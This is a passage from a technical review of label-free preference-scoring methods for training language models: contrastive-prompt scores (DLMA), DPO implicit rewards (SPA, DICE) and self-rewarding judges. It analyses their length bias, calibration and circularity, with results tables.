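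Bayes' rule lets us interpret R without that assumption. Suppose we don't know which prompt produced which answer. If both assignments are equally likely beforehand, the odds that y_w came from the positive prompt and y_l from the negative one, rather than the reverse, are exactly e^R. A score of 30 means odds of about ten trillion to one. R is therefore a very good test of which prompt produced which answer, but it measures quality only to the extent that the prompts change the answers' quality and nothing else. This is why RLCD's second rule matters even more for the score than for writing the answers.

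In one published example, a user wants help breaking up somebody's marriage. The positive prompt produced advice to see a lawyer or a counsellor, the negative prompt produced advice to spread rumours, and the score was 29.9. The second answer is clearly worse, but it also contains the words "as an AI I am able to generate content", which closely follow one of the paper's negative prompts. Those words are much more likely under that prompt than under a prompt about ethics. If that prompt produced the answer, the words probably raised the score without making the answer more harmful.

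### Length

R adds up log-probability ratios over all the tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, so longer answers tend to produce larger scores. Suppose the ratios favour the correct prompt by an average of 0.05 per token. A pair of 60-token answers then gives a score of 6, and a pair of 300-token answers gives a score of 30, even though the contrast per token is the same.

A difference in length can even change the sign of R. If y_w has 30 tokens that each contribute 0.2 in favour of the positive prompt, its total is 6. If y_l has 200 tokens that each contribute only 0.05, its total is 10 and R is −4. The average per token is four times as high for y_w, but its total is lower because it is shorter.

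Other probability-based scores do correct for length. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025), which describes a training method for small models, scores an answer by its log-probability under a language model, divided by the number of tokens. The case for dividing in DLMA is not entirely clear, because the margin in DPO is also a sum over tokens. A long pair has a larger offset, but it also needs a smaller change per token to reach a given margin. The correction would mainly affect the start of training, when every margin is zero and training pushes hardest to widen the margins of pairs with large scores. DLMA limits the most extreme scores by clamping them.

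### From the score to an offset

DLMA's loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(m - \beta_1\, \mathrm{clamp}(R, -40, 40)\big)$$

The clamp replaces any score above 40 with 40 and any score below −40 with −40. Liu and colleagues set β₁ to 0.2, so the offset lies between −8 and 8. They set the ordinary β in the margin to 0.1. As with any offset, the push on a pair is σ(δ − m), where δ is the offset. The table shows the push at the start of training and the margin at which it has fallen to 0.05.

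| Score R | Offset | Push at m = 0 | Margin where the push is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 or less | −8 | 0.0003 | Already below 0.05 |
| −6 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| 6.5 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.998 | 8.9 |
| 40 or more | 8 | 0.9997 | 10.9 |

A score of 30 doubles the starting push compared with plain DPO and keeps it strong for much longer. The score, R, measures how much switching from the negative prompt to the positive one raises the log-probability of y_w relative to y_l. Since β₁ is twice β, the margin reaches the offset only when training has raised it by 2R, twice as much as switching the prompts does. For a score of 30, this is a large increase of 60, which averages 0.3 per token across a pair of 100-token answers.

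A negative score means that the answer written under the negative prompt fits the positive prompt better than its partner does. DLMA then gives the pair less weight, but it never swaps the labels. In another published example, the request is for the easiest way to make someone cry. Under the positive prompt, the model suggested telling them that you never loved them and had been faking it all along. Under the negative prompt, it suggested cutting onions. The score was −6.0, which correctly indicated that the pair was mislabelled. But DPO still treats the cruel answer as the chosen one and makes it more probable relative to the onion answer, though the update is a little under half as strong as in plain DPO. Only a strongly negative score comes close to removing a pair from training.

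When Liu and colleagues measure the score's accuracy, they treat a negative R as a sign that the pair's labels should be swapped. Their training method is more cautious, keeping the labels but giving the pair less influence. If a correct pair wrongly gets a negative score, the model learns less from it but isn't trained to prefer the worse response.

### How often the score is right

Liu and colleagues tested the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about safety. They counted how often the sign of R agreed with GPT-4 and with people, and compared this with written verdicts from Llama 2 models. They used the dataset's original pairs, which came with human labels, and pairs the models generated under opposing prompts. People labelled a sample of 1,000 generated pairs.

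| Method | Original pairs, GPT-4 | Original pairs, people | Self-generated pairs, GPT-4 | Self-generated pairs, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict, 7B | 51.8% | 52.2% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Written verdict, 13B | 55.6% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 60.6% |
| Written verdict, 70B | 64.8% | 62.3% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Contrastive-prompt score, 7B | 53.8% | 51.0% | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| Contrastive-prompt score, 13B | 54.4% | 53.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% |

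On its own pairs, the 7B model's score was over 20 points more accurate than its written verdicts, and more accurate than the 70B model's written verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with people on 87.4% of the self-generated pairs, so the score is not far from what a much stronger judge could achieve. GPT-4's written verdicts were still more accurate than either Llama score, so the score's advantage over written verdicts depends on the model being a weak judge.

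The table doesn't compare the 77.4% with the result of RLCD's rule, which always prefers the answer from the positive prompt and uses no score. The two rules disagree only when R is negative, and Liu and colleagues report that most scores on these pairs were positive. The Bayesian reading predicts this, since the average R must be positive when the chosen answer came from the positive prompt. Much of the 77.4% may therefore come from how the model wrote the answers rather than from the rescoring.

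Two other results are better evidence that the size of the score carries information. Within the self-generated PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, GPT-4 preferred the answer from the positive prompt in 35% of comparisons when R was between 0 and 10, and in 80% when R was above 30. GPT-4's preference still rose with R when the model wrote both answers under the same ordinary prompt. Those pairs involved no opposing prompts, so R must have reflected something about the answers' content.

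The same figures show that the offset is badly calibrated. The 80% win rate for scores above 30 corresponds to log-odds of 1.4, but those scores produce offsets of at least 6. A score of 5 gives an offset of 1 and a starting push of 0.73, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO, yet the chosen answer won only 35% of the time in that group of pairs. Some of the other 65% were probably ties, because GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10 and could give both the same grade. Even so, DLMA strengthens the push on these pairs when it should arguably weaken it.

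### Why it fails on other models' text

On the dataset's original pairs, the 7B model's score agreed with GPT-4 53.8% of the time and with people 51.0% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. GPT-4's preferences were about the same at every level of R, so keeping only the pairs with high scores would not have helped.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the variety of the text. Two answers written by the policy itself usually share its vocabulary, tone and format, so the main difference between them may well be the quality that the prompts describe. Answers from other sources differ in many other ways, and the two prompts affect how likely those features are too. A prompt asking for a law-abiding, ethical answer will probably make formal language more likely. A polite, well-organised explanation of how to commit fraud could then score higher than a blunt refusal full of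 slang.

The Bayesian reading leads to the same conclusion. Asking which of two prompts produced an answer makes sense when one of them did. If neither did, the text is improbable under both, and R may reflect only which prompt fits an unfamiliar style less badly. R is still often large, because small differences in style add up over hundreds of tokens.

So the score may not work on UltraFeedback, on answers from a stronger model, or on any other text the policy did not write. The evidence covers only two sizes of Llama 2 and two safety datasets, and a newer model with a wider range of styles might do better. Anyone using R on such text would first have to check it against a labelled sample. RLCD's results suggest that training a preference model on the contrastive pairs does not solve the problem either. The preference model that Yang and colleagues trained on LLaMA-7B's pairs agreed with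 people on 64.4% of existing helpfulness comparisons but only 52.4% of harmlessness comparisons.

### What the score adds to training

Liu and colleagues compared DLMA with the starting model and three methods that also use no human preference labels: RLAIF, RLCD and context distillation, which fine-tunes the model to reproduce its behaviour under the positive prompt and uses no rejected answers. All the models had first been trained on the public Alpaca dataset to follow instructions. GPT-4 compared answers to 2,000 test questions from each of three sets: PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness and helpfulness halves of Anthropic's HH dialogues. The table gives the percentages of wins, losses and ties for the 7B version of DLMA.

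| DLMA against | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless | HH-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55 / 8 / 37 | 58 / 19 / 23 | 46 / 15 / 39 |
| RLAIF | 56 / 8 / 36 | 59 / 21 / 20 | 48 / 14 / 38 |
| Context distillation | 42 / 15 / 43 | 51 / 22 / 27 | 43 / 18 / 39 |
| RLCD | 43 / 25 / 32 | 41 / 27 / 32 | 39 / 21 / 40 |

RLAIF barely helped at this size, as expected from its written verdicts, and RLCD was the strongest competitor. The 13B results were similar, although two published sets of percentages do not add up to 100. A separate model that scores harmfulness gave the same ranking. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its average scores (lower is better) were 6.28 for the 7B starting model, 3.32 for RLCD and 1.92 for DLMA.

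DLMA also beat the starting model by 47% to 18% when the starting model was given the positive prompt. Training therefore did more than build the prompt into the model. In GPT-4's comparisons, DLMA did slightly better than models trained on the dataset's human labels. The perplexity of DLMA's text under GPT-3, a rough check on fluency, stayed close to the starting model's.

The comparison with RLCD does not isolate the score, because RLCD also uses a reward model and PPO. Liu and colleagues therefore removed parts of DLMA one at a time, using the 7B model and PKU-SafeRLHF. Against the version without the score, the full method won 30%, lost 17% and tied 53%. Against a version that generated both answers from a single prompt, it won 53%, lost 24% and tied 23%. The lead was 13 points in the first case and 29 in the second, so the opposing prompts mattered more than the score. (The paper's text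 appears to credit the score with 27 points, but in its table that figure belongs to the comparison with PPO.)

A lead of 13 points on 2,000 questions is too large to be sampling noise, but it may overstate what the individual scores contribute. Since most scores were positive, adding the offset also raised the average target margin, much as SimPO's constant target does. A fairer control would give every pair the average offset, or shuffle the scores among the pairs. If either version did as well as DLMA, the benefit would have come from larger target margins overall and not from matching the margin to each pair. The published ablations do not rule this out.

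DLMA also improved two other 7-billion-parameter models, though each was compared only with its own starting point. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Mistral trained with DLMA won 58% of comparisons and lost 19%, and Falcon won 54% and lost 18%. Liu and colleagues say that larger and more capable models still need testing, especially against RLAIF. In the RLCD results, relabelling by written verdict was harmful at 7 billion parameters but harmless at 30 billion, so the advantage of a probability-based score could also shrink in larger models.

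### Later work with opposing prompts

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applied the same contrast to single tokens. Tokens that are more likely under the positive prompt get more weight in the chosen answer and less in the rejected one. The paper has the same lead author as DLMA, so it is not an independent replication, but it does test again where the contrast works.

The token weights did not help on existing preference datasets. With Mistral 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, an automatic safety classifier passed 80.1% of answers after training with the weights and 81.2% after plain DPO. On Anthropic's dialogues the figures were 61.8% and 63.3%. The weights did help on pairs that Llama 2 7B had generated itself under opposing prompts, where they raised the pass rate from 49.8% with plain DPO to 68.3%. RLCD reached 57.8%. These results from trained models follow the same pattern as DLMA's accuracy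 test. Plain DPO on the dataset's original human-labelled pairs still did better, at 74.4%.

Training produced a much stronger contrast than prompting. One variant of TIS-DPO trains two extra copies of the model, one with ordinary DPO and one with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, and compares their probabilities. On the self-generated pairs, this raised the pass rate to 81.3%. On the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the Llama model's pass rate reached 96.7%, but there the two copies had learned from human labels.

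Work on newer models has mostly kept the opposing prompts and dropped the score. In *Self-Steering Optimization*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on answers to UltraFeedback's questions. They still used a larger outside model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write a good and a bad principle for each question. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on three kinds of data. In the first two rows, DPO started from models that had learned only to follow instructions, and in the last two, from the developers' fully trained versions.

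| Starting model | UltraFeedback's own pairs | Opposing principles | Self-Steering Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 22.0% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 20.2% | 37.7% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 20.4% | 34.7% | 36.5% |

Opposing principles did at least as well as UltraFeedback's own pairs in all four cases, without any rescoring. The gains did not extend to Qwen2 7B Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, which fell from 81.0% to 78.1% after training on the opposing principles but rose to 82.3% after training on UltraFeedback.

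The method in the last column of the table addresses a weakness that DLMA shares. A capable model rarely writes the kind of answer that a bad prompt produces, so making such answers even rarer changes little. Xiang and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the policy to write the pairs. Under the bad principle, this copy learned to favour the policy's ordinary answer over its good one. The rejected answers were then close to what the policy would normally write, but still worse than the chosen ones.

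Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, kept the two answers close in a simpler way. Their positive prompt asks for an answer worth 10 out of 10, and their negative prompt asks for one worth 3 in the first round of training, 5 in the second and 9 in the third. They chose this approach after finding that Mistral 7B gave more than 80% of its own answers a written grade of 4 out of 5, which left few useful differences between them. Their best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.5%, starting from models already trained on external preference data.

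They also criticise DLMA for generating its data only once and for not guaranteeing its quality. Their own method does not check its pairs after writing them, and their proof assumes that the model interprets each grade correctly. Neither they nor Xiang and colleagues tested R, so the results on Llama 3 and Qwen2 support writing answers under opposing prompts but add nothing to the 2024 ablation's evidence on the value of rescoring them. No independent test of the score on a newer model seems to have appeared.

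## Scores from the trained model's own probability ratios

The implicit reward compares the probabilities that a DPO-trained policy and the model it started from assign to the same answer under the same prompt, whereas a contrastive-prompt score compares one model's probabilities under two prompts. DPO uses the implicit reward only on training pairs, but it can be computed for any text. Scoring a new answer involves running it through both models, summing its token log-probabilities under each, subtracting the starting model's total from the trained policy's, and multiplying the result by β.

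Suppose the policy has written two answers to a question. The first has a log-probability of −50 under the policy and −56 under the reference model, so with β = 0.1 its implicit reward is 0.6. The second has a log-probability of −45 under the policy and −43 under the reference model, so its implicit reward is −0.2. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap of 0.8 into a 69% probability that the first answer is better. The first answer scores higher even though the policy is more likely to write the second, because the score measures only how preference training changed each answer's probability, and it raised the first and lowered the second.

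The score therefore needs an earlier source of preferences. Before any preference training, the policy and the reference model are identical and every answer scores zero. Afterwards, the score can extend to new answers only what the earlier labels taught. The hope is that a few thousand labels teach general habits, such as answering the question directly, that also apply to subjects the labels never covered. (*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the same score to select pairs from an existing dataset.)

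### Spreading 2,000 labels over 58,000 prompts

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a method called SPA on this idea. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. They ran DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs (3.3% of the dataset) labelled by a stronger model. From the rest of the dataset they kept only the prompts, split into sets of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 for three rounds of self-labelling.

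In each round of SPA, the latest model writes two answers to every prompt, and the answer with the higher implicit reward becomes the chosen one. DPO on these pairs produces the next model. SPA computes the implicit reward by comparing the latest model's probabilities with those of the original instruction-tuned model, so the labels reflect all the preference training so far. The DPO loss instead uses the latest model as the reference, so every margin starts at zero.

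Some of the labels will be wrong, so during training SPA gives a soft label of 0.9 to the 10% of pairs in which the policy is least confident. This reduces the weight on those pairs' gradients by about a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4 at a margin of zero. All the margins are zero at the start of training, so they can't yet be used to measure confidence, and SPA begins smoothing only after 20% of the training steps.

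The policy in training is a descendant of the model that produced the labels, so it may be confident about the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues try to get round this by imitating a more strongly trained model. A language model gives each possible next token a number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. SPA extrapolates the logits in the direction that training has moved them:

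$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\, h_\theta - \lambda\, h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

If training has raised a token's logit from 2.0 to 2.4, extrapolating with λ = 1/2 gives 2.6. SPA uses 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in its three rounds. The extrapolation adds almost no computation because the DPO loss already requires both sets of logits.

But the extrapolated model is not very independent of the policy. Its margin on a pair is (1 + λ)m − c, where m is the policy's margin and c comes from renormalising the probabilities at each token. Multiplying every margin by 1 + λ does not change their order, so only differences in c can change which pairs fall in the bottom tenth, which SPA smooths.

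### What SPA gained

The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. PairRM is a separate ranking model trained on about 500,000 comparisons. The judge is the instruction-tuned Mistral model, further trained on the 2,000 seed pairs rewritten as questions about which answer is better.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 7.58% | 4.72% | 6.34 |
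| DPO on the 2,000 seed labels | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| DPO on all of UltraFeedback | 11.75% | 10.03% | 6.87 |
| Three rounds with judge labels | 9.28% | 9.18% | 6.67 |
| Three rounds with PairRM labels | 11.87% | 9.46% | 6.98 |
| SPA, three rounds | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |

The paper's introduction gives the first MT-Bench score as 6.38. SPA doubled the starting model's length-controlled win rate and beat DPO trained on the full labelled dataset. PairRM did slightly better than SPA on MT-Bench. SPA improved on that benchmark overall, but it barely improved in coding and got worse in mathematics.

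Kim and colleagues suggest that PairRM fell behind because it is frozen while the policy's answers keep changing. The two methods scored about the same after the first round and diverged in the second. To compare the labels more directly, they took the model from SPA's first round, which scored 10.57%, and ran the second round with four kinds of labels and no smoothing.

| Source of the second-round labels | Length-controlled win rate |
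|---|---|
| Implicit reward against the original model | 15.08% |
| Implicit reward against the previous round's model | 13.73% |
| PairRM | 13.57% |
| Log-probability alone, no reference model | 12.83% |

The last row supports using a ratio, in which the reference model cancels much of the policy's existing preference for common mistakes. But the lead over PairRM is only 1.5 points. When Kim and colleagues repeated two rounds of SPA with three different samples of seed labels, the results were 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%, so a single run isn't enough to establish a lead that small.

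The same caution applies to the two corrections for wrong labels. Three rounds of self-labelling reached 14.41% without either correction. Smoothing raised this to 14.70%, and the extrapolated logits raised it to 15.39%. On MT-Bench, smoothing raised the score from 6.86 to 7.09, but the extrapolation lowered it to 6.94. Nearly all of SPA's improvement came from the self-labelled pairs, as expected given that smoothing changes the push so little.

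SPA also gained more when it started with more seed labels. Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 7.85% to 10.36% with about 500 seed labels, and from 11.37% to 18.52% with about 6,000. SPA gained less on stronger starting models, where it beat DPO on the seed labels alone by 0.9 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 1.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used no seed labels. They took Mistral's instruction-tuned model as the policy and its base model as the reference, and SPA raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.14% to 11.59% and the MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 7.12. The method still relied on earlier preferences. The ratio between those two models measures what instruction tuning changed, so the examples that Mistral's developers chose for that tuning took the place of the seed labels.

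### Why the implicit reward favours long answers

SPA's models wrote longer answers as training progressed. The average answer was 901 characters before preference training, 1,802 after DPO on the seed labels, and 2,749 after two rounds of SPA. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, SPA raised the raw win rate by 9.5 points over seed-label DPO but the length-controlled win rate by only 0.9 points, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

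The implicit reward tends to be higher for longer answers, partly because it is a sum over tokens. When the policy samples a token from its own distribution, the expected value of log(π_θ/π_ref) is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative. Each extra token therefore adds to the score on average, whatever the quality of the answer. The labels in the original data may also contribute, since annotators often prefer longer answers.

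Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect while developing their method, DICE, in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Unlike SPA, DICE starts from models already trained with DPO on all of UltraFeedback. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a pair. The chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although UltraFeedback's own pairs showed almost no difference in length.

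DICE corrects this with length-regularised reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty from each score:

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here |y| is the length of the answer in characters. Chen and colleagues set α to the value at which the chosen and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. They can find this value by choosing the pairs again from the same scored answers, without training another model. For the Zephyr model, α = 0.023 changed the average difference in length from 1,031 characters to −21.

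The other addition is experience replay, which mixes some of the original labelled pairs into each round so that the policy does not learn only from its own scores. The best share of original pairs was half for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, and a tenth for Llama 3 8B.

The next table shows the results after two rounds. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical questions, and Chen and colleagues used Mistral Large, a 123-billion-parameter model, to judge the answers.

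| Method | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69% | 10.17% | 18.20% | 22.32% |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 4.96% | 1.89% | 21.04% | 24.04% |
| The model's own written grades | 14.14% | 13.47% | 21.80% | 27.99% |
| DICE | 20.71% | 18.45% | 27.55% | 39.13% |

DICE raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores of both Llama and Zephyr by at least 8 points, though most of that gain disappeared in a third round. Training further on the old preference pairs helped Llama a little and made Zephyr much worse, so longer training alone does not explain the improvement.

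Chen and colleagues also tested the parts separately on Zephyr. These are the length-controlled win rates after one round, with the average answer length in characters.

| Training pairs | No penalty | α = 0.023 | α = 0.046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled only | 13.32% (2,570) | 18.88% (2,109) | 14.40% (876) |
| Half self-labelled, half original | 15.92% (2,600) | 19.03% (1,848) | 14.91% (1,185) |

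Without the length penalty or replay, the implicit reward improved Zephyr by only 0.6 points. The length penalty accounts for most of DICE's gain, but doubling it makes answers too short and loses most of that gain. Replay added 2.6 points without the penalty but almost nothing with it. Over two rounds, replay's benefit was somewhat larger. The best result with replay was 20.71% for Zephyr, against 18.88% without it, and 27.55% for Llama, against 26.93%. However, the Zephyr results do not follow a smooth pattern, since a replay share of one quarter did worse than no replay.

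The usual alternative, a length penalty inside the DPO loss, reached 16.30% at best on the same self-labelled pairs. Penalising length does not always help. When Kim and colleagues added a similar penalty to SPA, answers were about 300 characters shorter after two rounds, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 16.23% to 14.46%.

### Is the implicit reward a good judge?

Chen and colleagues compared the implicit reward with two separate reward models on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. They conclude that the implicit reward has an advantage on the policy's own text. But the pairs came from DICE's training set, which was built by using the implicit reward to pick the best and worst of 16 answers.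 The pairs were therefore selected for a large gap in the implicit reward's scores, but not in the other models' scores.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The implicit reward fitted its training data about as well as a separate reward model but was less accurate on unfamiliar data, by 3% on average over five such settings and by 7% in the worst one.

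In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared scores from the trained model's own probability ratios with those from a separate preference model. They trained both scorers on the same data, starting from the same small Pythia models, and tested how accurately each picked the best and worst of up to 16 generated answers. The separate preference model was more accurate throughout. Its task may have been easier because the true preferences, supplied by a larger reward model, followed the same Bradley-Terry form that it used.

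Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parameters that turn the network's internal state into a score. A separate preference model adds a single linear layer with one output. The implicit reward uses the layer that produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and adds up a ratio for each token in the answer, so it can fit far more patterns, including accidental ones. When the researchers flipped training labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise them completely, while the separate model stayed at chance.

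The implicit reward is still usable, since it carries useful information and needs no extra training. But if there are enough labels to run DPO, there are also enough to train a separate preference model, which may well score responses more accurately.

### Using English preferences to score other languages

The implicit reward can also carry preferences from one language to another. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from the Llama 3 model that DICE used, which had been trained on English preference data. They translated 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and the model wrote ten answers to each translated prompt in the same language as the prompt.

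One method scores a German answer by computing its implicit reward under the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply only in German. The score therefore depends on how English preference training changed the probability of the German text. The method subtracts a length penalty, as DICE does, and trains with DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answers.

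On a multilingual version of AlpacaEval 2, the average length-controlled win rate across the five languages rose from 12.27% to 18.24% over two rounds. The win rate in English rose from 17.24% to 21.19%. The length penalty helped here too. After the first round, the average was 16.52% with the penalty and 14.25% without it.

Yang and colleagues compared this English-prompt score with two alternatives. Its labels matched GPT-4o's for 61% to 69% of pairs in the four other languages. Agreement was 54% to 57% when they used a prompt in the answer's own language, and 46% to 48%, no better than guessing, when they translated the answer into English. These figures come from 100 pairs per language, and they exaggerate the English-prompt score's advantage because the researchers used that score to select the pairs.

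The training results are better evidence. After one round, labels from English prompts improved every language by 3.2 to 5.5 points. Labels from prompts in the original language improved French by 4.1 points but barely improved German, and labels from translated answers made every language except English worse. In a second experiment, win rates, uncorrected for length, rose in languages with less training text, from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

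### The circularity objection

A policy trained on its own implicit rewards is trained to match scores it already gives, so under some conditions the training changes nothing. For example, the gradient is zero when the soft label equals the policy's current preference probability and the score and the loss use the same reference model.

Drawing the labels at random does not help. Suppose the policy gives the first of two answers a probability p = σ(m) of being better, and a program marks the first answer as chosen with probability p. The expected push towards the first answer is

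$$p\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = p - \sigma(m) = 0$$

If p is 0.7, a push of 0.3 towards the first answer occurs 70% of the time and a push of 0.7 away from it occurs 30% of the time. These pushes average to zero, so individual updates move the policy only as noise.

SPA and DICE avoid this result in two ways. First, they use hard labels, so an answer with a probability of 0.7 gets a label of 1, which would give a push of 0.3 even if the reference model were unchanged. Second, they reset the reference model in the DPO loss to the latest policy, which makes the margin zero and the policy's probability, as computed in the loss, 0.5. A soft label of 0.7 would then give a push of 0.2, and a hard label gives 0.5. After the reset, the loss no longer reflects what the policy has already learned, so training reinforces the same preference again.

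The soft-label case shows where this leads. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. After the reset, training stops when the new margin reaches 0.85, and the gap measured against the original model is then twice as large, at 1.69, or a probability of 0.84. If π_init is the original model and π₀ the policy after its first DPO training, a perfect fit to every pair gives

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}$$

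The original objective would give this policy with the same reward and half the β. The self-labels only weaken the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point, and add no information about which answers are good.

In later rounds of this idealised process, the gap keeps doubling if the scores always compare the policy with the original model, as in SPA. If they compare the policy with the previous round's model, as in DICE, the gap grows by the same amount each round. The order within each pair stays the same in both cases.

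Errors grow in the same way as correct preferences. Suppose the first DPO training left the policy preferring the wrong explanation for stale bread with probability 0.55. Doubling the log-odds in each of three rounds would raise this to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.83. Hard labels amplify the error more, because they give this pair the same initial gradient weight, 0.5, as a pair that the policy scores at 0.95.

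In practice, training can still improve a policy because pairs share parameters, so learning from many clear pairs can reverse how the policy ranks an unclear one. The first DPO training may also have stopped too early, in which case further training in the same direction helps. DICE adds information from outside the score as well. Its length penalty reflects a human judgement that longer answers are not better in themselves, and replay brings back the original labels. Zephyr's small gain when Chen and colleagues removed both is consistent with this account. They warn that a model trained only on its own data "may keep reinforcing its current 'belief'".

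The choice of reference model for scoring matters for the same reason. A score computed against the previous round's model measures only what the latest round changed, which was driven by the policy's own labels, while a score computed against the original model also includes the effect of the first labelled data. Scoring against the original model did better in both direct comparisons, with 15.08% versus 13.73% in SPA's second round and 18.24% versus 16.74% in the cross-lingual experiment.

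Zhang and colleagues showed that training on hard labels can fail badly when the scorer is poor. They flipped a share of the labels in a human preference dataset, fitted a preference model to the result, and used it to label a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's answers for three rounds of DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, the policy's average win rate against the starting model's answers and the dataset's chosen answers still rose, from 41% after the first round to 54% after the third. With 45% flipped, it fell from 19% to 13% and then 11%, while plain DPO on the same noisy labels reached 38%. The preference model was separate from the policy and stayed fixed, so circularity did not contribute to the decline. With a self-reward, the scorer would also have learned from the wrong labels after every round.

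## Scores the model writes as a judge

A judge score is a grade or verdict that the policy writes when asked to evaluate an answer. Developers can describe what they want in ordinary language and read the model's reasons, which they can't do with scores computed from token probabilities. But the model has to be a competent judge. In the DLMA experiments, written verdicts from Llama 2 7B agreed with people on only 52% to 57% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues used a 70B model and trained it to grade answers before using its grades.

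### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote several answers to each prompt and ranked them. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 of the top-ranked answers to make it follow instructions. The dataset has rankings but no written grades, so they had this model grade the human answers and kept only the gradings that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. They also discarded some of the gradings that gave a 4, because that score was so common. They then trained the first policy on the remaining gradings and the top-ranked answers.

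The judge gives each answer up to five points. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being expert with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total.

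The wording of the rubric mattered a lot. Before any training on gradings, the model put 65.1% of pairs of human answers in the right order with this rubric, but only 26.6% with an older one that described five levels of quality as alternatives. None of the newer rubric's five points is explicitly awarded for correctness, so a fluent, well-organised but wrong explanation, such as that refrigerators dry bread out, could easily earn a 4.

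In each round, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts modelled on eight examples. The policy writes four answers to each prompt and grades each answer three times. DPO with β = 0.1 then trains the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, leaving out ties.

The grades determine the labels and filter out ties, but they do not weight the loss. A pair graded 5 and 1 counts the same as a pair graded 4 and 3.67.

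| Policy | Trained on | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer, characters | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Seed data | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Second | 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Third | 6,942 self-graded pairs | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but only the last two use self-rewards. The win rates are not corrected for length, and the third policy's answers were more than twice as long as the first's, so some of the gain may come from length. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the third policy beat the second on 47.7% of 256 prompts and lost on 12.5%. The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and also preferred the later policies.

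The last column uses human-written answers held back from training. Most of the improvement in judging came from the seed gradings, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding rounds added another three points, even though they included no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the grading instructions better.

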